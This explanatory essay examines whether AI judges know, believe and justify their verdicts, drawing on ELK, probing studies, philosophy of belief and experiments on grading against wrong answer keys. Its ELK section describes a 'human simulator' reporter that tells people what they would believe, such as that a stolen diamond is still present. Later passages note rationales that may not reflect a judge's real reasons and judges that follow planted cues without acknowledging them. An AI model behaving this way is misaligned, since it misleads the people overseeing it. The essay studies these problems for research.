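AI safety researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it has worked out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a standard example. A camera films a diamond on a pedestal. One model, the predictor, predicts what will happen in the room and what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

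The reporter could be a direct translator, which bases its answers on what the predictor has worked out about the room, or a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. As long as the diamond stays on the pedestal, both say it is there. If a thief takes it and hacks the camera to show it still in place, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

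The same contrast applies to judges. Suppose a developer trains a judge on the verdicts of someone who knows the capitals of France, Egypt and Japan but thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and suppose the judge has the right information about all four countries. The direct translator bases its verdict on that information, while the human simulator predicts what the person would say.

| Answer | In the training set | Person's verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator |
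|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, for France | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Lyon, for France | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Cairo, for Egypt | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Osaka, for Japan | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Sydney, for Australia | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both judges match the person on all four training examples and earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Adding Sydney to the training set with the person's verdict makes the reward favor the human simulator, which matches all five verdicts, while the direct translator matches only four. If the developer took the verdict from an atlas instead, the direct translator would earn more reward, but this is only possible for questions that somebody has already answered correctly.

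By assumption, the model has the right information about Australia, so the human simulator's mistake doesn't come from lacking it. The human simulator may also know which answers this person would approve, something the direct translator doesn't use.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it also published counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal. One idea is to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state has hardly changed. For example, a thief might repeatedly put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The direct translator answers much as it did about the ninth attempt, while the human simulator switches to reporting that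 the diamond is safe. The centre objects that the predictor might represent the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would barely change the predictor's state but could greatly change what the sentence describes, and the direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

### Looking for knowledge without human labels

Since human labels can favour the human simulator, it would help to find out what a model has worked out without using any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search. They write out a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, once with "Yes" after it and once with "No". The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its internal activity. They remove the average difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No"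 texts, then train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a total of zero, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The calculation doesn't require the right answer about cats. Burns and colleagues thought the method would find truth because few other features inside a language model would be consistent in this way.

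In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test. For example, suppose h is 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)², which is zero, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. This animal probe therefore scores as well as one that detects truth. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

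One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added. When the prompt instead included the opinion of Alice, an invented expert on reviews, the probes detected Alice's opinion rather than the review's.

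In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes still did well on other topics, and they differed from the successful ones only in the random numbers that training started from.

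Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's opinion itself. With the film reviews, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matched the one at the end of the prompt. This can't explain the results on companies, where she gave no word to match, but a probe might have reversed its answer for one topic there.

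The consistency requirement seems to contribute little to the method's predictions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler method, which ignores consistency and looks for the main dimension of variation, made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to the original method's assumption that knowledge is the second most prominent feature. The method removes the most prominent one by removing the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, but the next may be something other than knowledge.

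Adding more consistency requirements might not help isolate the model's own beliefs, if it has any, because someone else's beliefs can be just as consistent. Burns has suggested that few enough features might meet such requirements that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

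The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who takes every question literally and ignores popular myths. They also improved when the prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor, so the character may not have mattered much. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not be sensitive to such instructions. But the model may work out different things after different prompts, in which case a good probe should give different results.

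These experiments undermine a method of finding out what a model knows, but they do not show that the model had no knowledge to find. In the film-review experiment, the model's internal activity split into two groups by Alice's opinion, and each group was still divided between positive and negative reviews. A classifier given the correct labels worked well in all the experiments. The model therefore had information about the review even when Alice's opinion of it was the most prominent feature. That counts against the stronger premise, since a model can represent a character's opinion without losing the information that contradicts it. However, the classifier needed correct labels, and for questions like the one about Sydney, the person supplying them would get them wrong.

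## Belief: whether the judge takes its verdict to be true

Something can contain information without believing it. A library, for example, contains the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia but has no beliefs. On the classical analysis of knowledge, a judge that prefers the answer "Canberra" knows that the answer is correct only if it also believes this, and philosophers disagree about what belief requires.

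### Three accounts of belief

On one account, believing something means having an inner representation of it that guides what one does. A judge would believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia if some state of its network represented that claim and helped produce the verdict. Storing the claim without using it would not be enough, so a verdict that came only from matching words with a reference answer is no evidence of a belief about Australia.

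On a second account, a belief is a set of dispositions, whatever internal process produces them. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so when asked, address a letter to the parliament there, and be surprised to hear otherwise. The judge's preference for Canberra is one such disposition. A judge with this belief should also prefer Canberra when the answers swap places, name Canberra when asked for the capital, and mark down an essay that puts the parliament in Sydney. GPT-4 calculated the bookshop bill correctly on its own but then approved a wrong total as a judge. On this account, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it believed that the bill was $280, because it had some of the relevant dispositions and lacked others.

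On the third account, interpretivism, a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who worked from behaviour alone. David Lewis posed the related problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the facts about him as a physical system. For a language model, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, such as its weights, activations and training history. He says that Goldstein and Levinstein, and Lederman and Mahowald, have applied interpretivism to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein have also applied theories that say a state's content depends on what causes it or what it carries information about.

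An interpretivist can't tell from a single verdict what the judge believes. If the judge picks Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital, it may believe that Canberra is the capital and aim to pick the correct answer. The verdict would make equal sense if the judge believed that Sydney was the capital and aimed to mislead, or if it tended to pick whichever answer came first. Thousands of verdicts would narrow down the explanations. If assuming that the judge picks what it believes to be correct predicts its verdicts on new questions better than assuming that it picks the more familiar wording, the interpretivist has a reason to attribute beliefs to it, though some philosophers would call such attributions only a useful way of talking.

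Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and suppositions. The Canberra verdict shows why the log would need to include the attitudes as well as the propositions. One judge's log might list the goal of picking the correct answer and the judgement that Canberra is the capital. Another's might list the goal of picking what the rater would pick and the judgement that the rater thinks Canberra is the capital. Both judges reach the same verdict, but only the first relies on a belief about Australia.

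He also separates stored beliefs from judgements active at a given moment. In a neural network, stored beliefs would be in the weights and active judgements in the activations. A judge could store the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital and still never form the active judgement that the answer it is grading is wrong. This is one way to describe a model that answers well and grades badly.

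According to Chalmers, most theories determine what an internal state represents by looking at what it correlates with, how the system uses it, or both. He gives an example of the second approach, in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome would be able to do both.

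Chalmers is willing to count much simpler states as attitudes of a generalised kind. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. A judge very probably has attitudes in this sense, and we can say so without first deciding whether it has a mind. But if such attitudes are enough for belief, the belief condition excludes very little, since a thermostat meets it too.

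### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) develop the first account further. They look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of inferring beliefs from behavior fail for language models. We can learn which of two things a person thinks more likely by asking them to pick one and offering a dollar if it turns out true. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear that it would care. They add that language models do little besides produce text. This is less true now that models also work as agents, but it still applies to a judge that returns a single letter.

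They propose four requirements that a representation can meet to different degrees. The better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

The first is accuracy, which means that what researchers read off the representation should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to be right and can check. A judge would need an internal signal that separates correct from incorrect answers to questions like the one about Canberra. Researchers could not run this test on whether an essay is insightful or whether free will exists, because those questions have no agreed answers. A probe can also easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took statements to be true, but none of the statements contained "not". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from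 over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe trained on answers such as "The capital is Canberra" could fail in the same way on "The capital is not Sydney".

The second is coherence. If the representation marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the denial as false and the paraphrase "Australia's capital is Canberra" as true. It should also handle combinations, marking "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Lyon is the capital of France" as false. Some researchers go further and define a model's beliefs by the logical consistency of its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein, like Farquhar and colleagues, think coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs.

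The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. A signal that picks out correct answers in geography should also pick them out in arithmetic. The evidence is somewhat discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negative. They admit that this requirement is pragmatic, meant to make the representation useful to researchers. It seems the least important of the four for deciding whether a judge believes something, because we would still say that a person had beliefs about geography and arithmetic if their brain stored the two in different formats.

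The fourth, use, matters most for a judge. The model has to use the representation as a belief to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by altering the internal states that seemed to encode truth, so that the rest of the network would process a true statement as false, and checking whether the model then labelled it false. To test the Canberra verdict, researchers would shift the representation of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards false and check whether the judge switched to Sydney.

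That result alone would not distinguish a belief from a mere push towards the word "Canberra". Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help liars as much as honest speakers, though the two go on to say different things. This suggests a stricter test, in which the prompt asks the judge for the *worse* answer. If the judge has a belief, the same alteration should now move its verdict the other way, from Sydney to Canberra, because a belief combines with whatever goal the prompt sets. An association between a question and a word need not do so.

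### Grading by a wrong answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment in which judges would make mistakes if they relied on their own view of the facts. They gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judges had to mark the candidate correct if it agreed with the reference. The researchers then replaced the references with wrong ones.

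The questions came from four datasets, with 1,000 each from SciQ (science), NQ-Open and PopQA (both general knowledge), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. In a random swap, the wrong reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a judge might read that the University of California has 126 campuses instead of 10. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 made up a believable error, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the wrong reference. The judge should accept the candidate that matches the reference in the prompt and reject the other.

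On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50, and the results for each kind of answer show that GPT-4o came close to doing that. With the wrong reference in the prompt, the judges made the required decision in these percentages of cases:

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the wrong reference | Rejects the original answer, which no longer matches |
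|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7 | 24.0 |

A judge that followed the reference perfectly would score 100 in both columns, and one that ignored it and graded by accurate knowledge of science would score 0 in both. GPT-4o usually rejected the false answer even though it matched the reference, and usually rejected the true answer because it didn't match. It apparently accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and what the model had stored. The small Qwen-3 model seems to have accepted an answer that agreed with either one. Of the five models, Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading by what it had stored instead of by the reference.

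Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges relying too much on parametric knowledge. Something like this must be happening, because the judges did well when the reference was the true answer, and matching an answer to a reference is no harder when the reference is false. Three further results help show what kind of reliance it is.

In one test, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open, judges were nearly as accurate with one reference as with the other. The researchers conclude that judges can follow a swapped reference when it doesn't contradict them, and the result does rule out the idea that swapping in itself confuses judges. But if belief were driving the verdicts, judges should have been less accurate with the original reference than with the new one,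 because the original was now the one that contradicted them. Perhaps the judges held these answers only weakly. Some of the disagreements were also slight. When asked for a word that means the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the reference was "separationism".

In another test, judges did worse when the wrong reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It is odd for a belief to work this way, because a judge that believes John Hurt played the Elephant Man has as much reason to reject Dwayne Johnson as the little-known Jeong Ji-u. The difference suggests that part of the effect comes from how much the model associates with the wrong name. But the judge might also know facts about Johnson that independently rule him out, so the result isn't conclusive.

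The last of the three fits belief better. On FreshQA, the judges deferred more readily to a wrong reference on questions about fast-changing facts. A sensible person who last checked the facts a year ago would do the same. But a model has also seen such facts stated less consistently, so weak association would have the same effect.

### Belief, association or disobedience

A teaching assistant who is told to mark strictly by an answer key that gives Sydney as Australia's capital can mark "Sydney" correct while still believing that the capital is Canberra. Chalmers would list both a belief that Canberra is the capital and a supposition that Sydney is. Beliefs guide action by way of goals, and the belief about Canberra has no role when the goal is to apply the key. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore look more like stored information affecting a task from which it should have been excluded than like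 belief guiding action.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the judge assumed the answer key contained a mistake. The standard prompt in the experiment defined correct answers by their agreement with a "gold target" but didn't warn that the target might be false. An assistant who saw "126" in the key as the number of University of California campuses might reasonably assume it was a typing error and refuse to mark that answer correct. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o that the target might differ from its own knowledge and that it had to grade by the target alone, the drop on SciQ shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1. Most of the drop therefore remained even with an explicit instruction.

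Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised the drop on random swaps to 66.2 points but slightly lowered the drop on plausible swaps, from 22.0 to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random swap into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o overrode the reference in its written reasoning. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate wrong. This is the study's best evidence for something like belief, because the model used the claim about Shere Khan as a premise and drew a conclusion from it, whereas a simple association would only make "Bing Russell" an unlikely answer. The written reasoning might misdescribe how the model reached its verdict,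 but adding it did change the verdict in these 50 cases.

GPT-5's drop never exceeded 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. If the size of the drop measured the strength of a judge's beliefs, GPT-5 would have the weakest beliefs of the thirteen, which is hard to believe. The way Lee and colleagues chose the plausible swaps gives a better explanation. They first asked every judge whether each wrong answer was correct, and kept only those that all thirteen rejected. So GPT-5 had rejected every one of these answers when asked directly, but on SciQ it accepted 99.8 per cent of them when they matched the reference. It had the information and set it aside, as the assistant does. If its verdict expresses any belief, it is that the answer matches the reference.

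A judge's verdict can therefore be poor evidence of what the judge takes to be true, even when the judge is working perfectly. Developers who want to know which city GPT-5 takes to be the capital of Australia should leave the reference answer out of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues also claim that larger models are no less vulnerable, and call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their figures only partly support this. On SciQ with random swaps, the drop grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family, from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. On PopQA, the drop for the same three models shrank with size, from 15.0 points to 11.2 and 7.3. Among the Qwen-3 models trained to reason before answering, the drop on SciQ fell from 40.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 13.8 at 30 billion. Among OpenAI's models, it was 48.7 points for GPT-4o, 41.1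 for GPT-4.1 and 2.3 for GPT-5. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, but "fundamental" seems too strong, because GPT-5, one of the thirteen judges, had nearly overcome it.

### How the prompt changes what a model takes to be true

Newer models do not always keep the prompt and their stored information apart so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified the answer a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its earlier answer. The effect is much larger than the one Lee and colleagues found for GPT-5, but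 the tasks also differed. Checking whether two answers match is easier than answering a question from a text that one has reason to reject.

Conflict also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy when it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed, 71.8 with an absurd one and 33.7 with a plausible one. The answers that gave way may still have been outright beliefs. The questions came from collections in which real sources disagree, so a plausible passage was evidence. A person may change their mind after reading good evidence against their view, and they can't then answer from the old view just because someone tells them to ignore what they read. Absurd passages moved the model much less, which also counts in favour of belief.

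Sun, Bai and Dredze suspect that conflict will bias stronger models as judges too, but they measured this only for GPT-4o, on 50 examples. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.90. In one example, the question was whether one can treat toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil. The answer repeated the passage faithfully and matched the reference, "Yes". GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, and many people would also hesitate to mark it correct.

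If judges have beliefs, their confidence should also rise and fall with the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o using Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. Evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, counts against it if it lowers that probability, and is irrelevant if it leaves it unchanged. The models answered questions and stated their confidence, with and without various passages. On 200 SciQ questions, GPT-4o's average confidence rose from 0.925 with no passage to 0.986 with one that supported the right answer. A passage of contrary statements lowered it to 0.875. But a passage from another question, which should have made no difference, lowered it more, to 0.861.

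The most startling result was on school mathematics problems, where worked solutions that conflicted with the correct ones raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. This may not violate the Bayesian rule, which compares two probabilities of the *same* hypothesis. The model gave a new answer each time, so the second figure may be its confidence in the flawed solution's conclusion. A person persuaded by a bad argument would be confident in its conclusion too. The result for irrelevant passages is harder to reconcile with the rule, and it suggests that the two models' stated confidence was at best a rough guide to any degree of belief. The test is simpler with a judge because the hypothesis stays fixed. Researchers could ask for its confidence that the Canberra answer is correct, add a passage and ask again.

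### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Davidson also argued that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He thought that a believer has to understand that it could be mistaken, which requires grasping the difference between how things are and how somebody takes them to be. Many philosophers find this too demanding, since dogs and babies seem to believe things without any thoughts about belief. If Davidson is right, a judge could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still have no beliefs.

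In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell belief from fact. They collected 1,000 sentences, half true and half slightly altered to be false, and used them to make 13,000 questions. The most revealing questions had the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when p was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. GPT-4 scored 93.4 and 22.0 per cent. When a user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o answered that this was impossible to determine.

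The models did better on false beliefs when the believer was somebody else, so they did not fail simply because they lacked the concept of belief. Averaged over fifteen models, accuracy on false beliefs was 54.4 per cent for "I believe" and about 81 per cent for "James believes" or "Mary believes". The pattern is sharper in later models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the journal version of the study, models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, but only 1.6 per cent less likely when the belief was third-person.

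Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer the convincing explanation that models often judge whether the claim is true instead of whether the speaker believes it. They gave the "Do I believe" questions to ten open-weight models, including some from 2026, and varied the verb. Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I believe" and 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". Much of the models' written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, and in those cases accuracy on false claims was 25.1 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent in the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over "believe" and three similar verbs.

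GPT-4o made this same mistake with the wrong answer keys. In both experiments, models were asked to report something other than whether a claim was true, but its truth affected their answers anyway. The errors that Suzgun and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that models lack the concept of belief. They are also some evidence that models distinguish true claims from false ones and act on the difference, which is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by accuracy and use.

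Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that models do not firmly grasp that knowledge implies truth. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told that James knows that Mary knows that p, and was asked whether p is true, it answered yes in only 35.8 per cent of the cases where p was true. GPT-4o answered yes in 95.0 per cent, so the weakness seems limited to some models.

Psychologists test whether children understand belief with stories in which a character misses an event and therefore believes something false. Language models respond to what the characters have seen, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that they perform worse than people and that small changes to a story can cause them to make mistakes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that, across 41 open-weight models, sensitivity to what characters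 know increased with model size. Good scores may overstate what the models understand, because the test is famous. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the story was a classic false-belief test.

All of these tests concern other people's beliefs, whereas Davidson's condition requires recognising that one could be wrong oneself. Marking an answer wrong at least involves the contrast he had in mind, between what someone has claimed and what is true. GPT-4o drew this contrast explicitly in the *Jungle Book* case, when it wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan. To meet Davidson's condition, it would have to recognise that its own verdict could also be wrong.

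## Justification and luck: when a correct verdict is more than a lucky one

A judge that believes the Canberra answer is correct has a true belief, but on the classical analysis it also needs justification to know it. Philosophers disagree about whether justification comes from the reliability of the process behind a belief or from the believer's reasons, and a judge can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

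### Reliability and reasons

Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism in the 1970s, held that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to have an argument or know that the process is reliable. A judge that prints a single digit without any reasoning could therefore be justified, as long as its process usually produces correct verdicts.

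Internalists think reliability isn't enough for justification. They require reasons that the believer can bring to mind, such as evidence or memories. Laurence BonJour argued for this with the story of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but BonJour thinks he is irrational to trust what must seem to him a mere hunch. A language model that judges an output by printing a single digit is in much the same position, since it gives a verdict that may be reliable but comes with no reasons.

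Internalism has trouble with ordinary memory, though. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it. If they can still be justified, it is hard to see why a fact stored in a model's weights should need more support. An internalist might reply that people have a further reason for their belief, because they know their memory for capitals is generally good. By that standard, a model acting as a judge would also need some information about its own track record.

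### Whether the rationale is the judge's reason

Many judge models write a rationale, which seems to provide the justification internalists require, but a good rationale justifies a verdict only if the verdict depends on it. A person can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for a bad one. For example, a juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but votes to convict out of prejudice is not justified in that verdict.

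A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to compare two answers, explain its view briefly and then print its choice in square brackets. It also tells the judge not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers. Because the explanation comes before the choice, it can produce the choice, which it could not do if it came afterwards. But the model may already favour one answer before it starts writing, and then write an explanation to fit.

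A judge's stated reasoning seems to affect its verdict in some cases but not in others. When GPT-4o graded by wrong answer keys, asking it to reason first changed some of its verdicts. But *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen, et al., 2026) cites a study in which judges followed planted cues and never acknowledged them. If the supposed author's name decided a verdict and the rationale discusses only accuracy, the rationale doesn't give the actual reason for the verdict.

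One way to check whether a verdict depends on the judge's stated rationale is to edit the rationale and leave the answers alone. Suppose the judge writes that Australia's parliament is in Canberra, and a researcher changes this to Sydney before the judge gives its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, that sentence probably wasn't the reason for it, though the judge may have had a second reason that was enough by itself.

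*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It tests whether judges can tell if documents are current, and it scores the reason a judge gives for flagging a problem, because a judge can easily flag something for the wrong reason in this task. This catches some lucky verdicts that a count of correct flags would miss, though not those where the judge states the right reason but relies on another.

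### Which process has to be reliable

Reliabilism avoids these difficulties but has one of its own. Suppose a judge grades answers to 1,000 questions, 800 of which it could have answered itself. It grades 95 per cent of those 800 correctly, but only 60 per cent of the other 200. That makes 760 + 120 = 880 correct verdicts, or 88 per cent.

Whether a right verdict from the group of 200 looks justified depends on how we describe the process behind it. If the process was "grading answers", it is right 88 per cent of the time and the verdict looks justified. If it was "grading answers to questions the judge can't answer", it is right 60 per cent of the time, not much better than a coin flip. We could even narrow it to "grading this answer to this question on this occasion", which has a perfect record because it happened only once and the verdict was right. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed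 this objection, known as the generality problem, in the 1990s. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and reliabilism needs a principled way to choose one.

One plausible test of whether a judge's correct verdict is more than lucky is whether the judge can answer the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this ability matters. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Experts labelled each response correct or incorrect, with instructions to fail it if any part was wrong. Five of the models then served as judges. Because the experts had also marked the judges' own responses, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it hadn't.

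They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. If half of all answers are correct and the judge approves half, pₑ is 0.5. In the invented example, 95 per cent would then give a κ of 0.90 and 60 per cent only 0.20. These are the real results when judges had to pick the correct response from a pair:

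| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | With expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. GPT-4o mostly lacked the answer, since an expert's reference answer brought its κ back up to 0.83. The reference would not have helped so much if these questions were simply harder to grade. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answers as references, its κ dropped to 0.16. These are 2024 models, and newer ones can answer more questions. That should move questions from the right half of the table to the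 left, but the difference between the halves should remain.

A judge's overall accuracy therefore mixes two different processes, and a reliabilist has good reason to assess them separately, because in only one of them can the judge compare the response with an answer it could produce itself. There are other sensible ways to divide verdicts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice but better at spotting violent content. Bavaresco (2025) reports that reliability also varies with the property judged and with whether a person or a model wrote the text. A verdict falls under all these descriptions at once, so separating the two processes reduces the generality problem but doesn't solve it.

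### When grading means solving

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) express the link between grading and answering as a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference answer works out its own and approves any response that matches it. Let c be the share of questions the judge solves and k the number of possible answers. The judge then approves a correct response with probability c. It approves a wrong one only if it made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

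They measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Take every pairing of one correct and one wrong response, and count how often the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct responses score 5 and 3, and two wrong ones score 4 and 3. The 5 beats both wrong responses, the other correct one loses to the 4 and ties with the 3, and the AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Under their assumptions,

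AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

A judge that solves 60 per cent of four-option questions would reach 0.73. One that solves 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, would reach 0.5. If the judge and the answering model tend to make the same mistakes, the judge does worse than the formula predicts, so the prediction is an upper limit.

The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet as the judge. On factual questions, it solved 56.7 per cent, which gives an AUROC limit of 0.78, and its actual AUROC was 0.74. On research mathematics with five options, it solved 26.7 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.54, and its AUROC was 0.49. One result exceeded the limit: Claude Haiku scored 0.79 on graduate-level science questions, where the formula gives a limit of 0.69.

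They suggest that easy questions may explain this. A judge could beat chance without reading any answers by approving every answer to an easy-looking question, because easy questions get more correct answers. Comparing only responses to the same question removes this advantage, and on the factual questions it lowered Sonnet's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.74. The science questions had only one response each, so this comparison was not possible for them. The confound matters because a judge can be skilled at recognising easy questions without knowing anything about the answer it is judging.

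The formula also doesn't cover tasks where checking is easier than solving. A judge might fail to find a proof itself but notice that a step in the proof it is checking divides by zero. Chen, Wei and colleagues restrict their claim to questions that have a single answer and no such shortcut for checking it.

### Grading with and without an answer key

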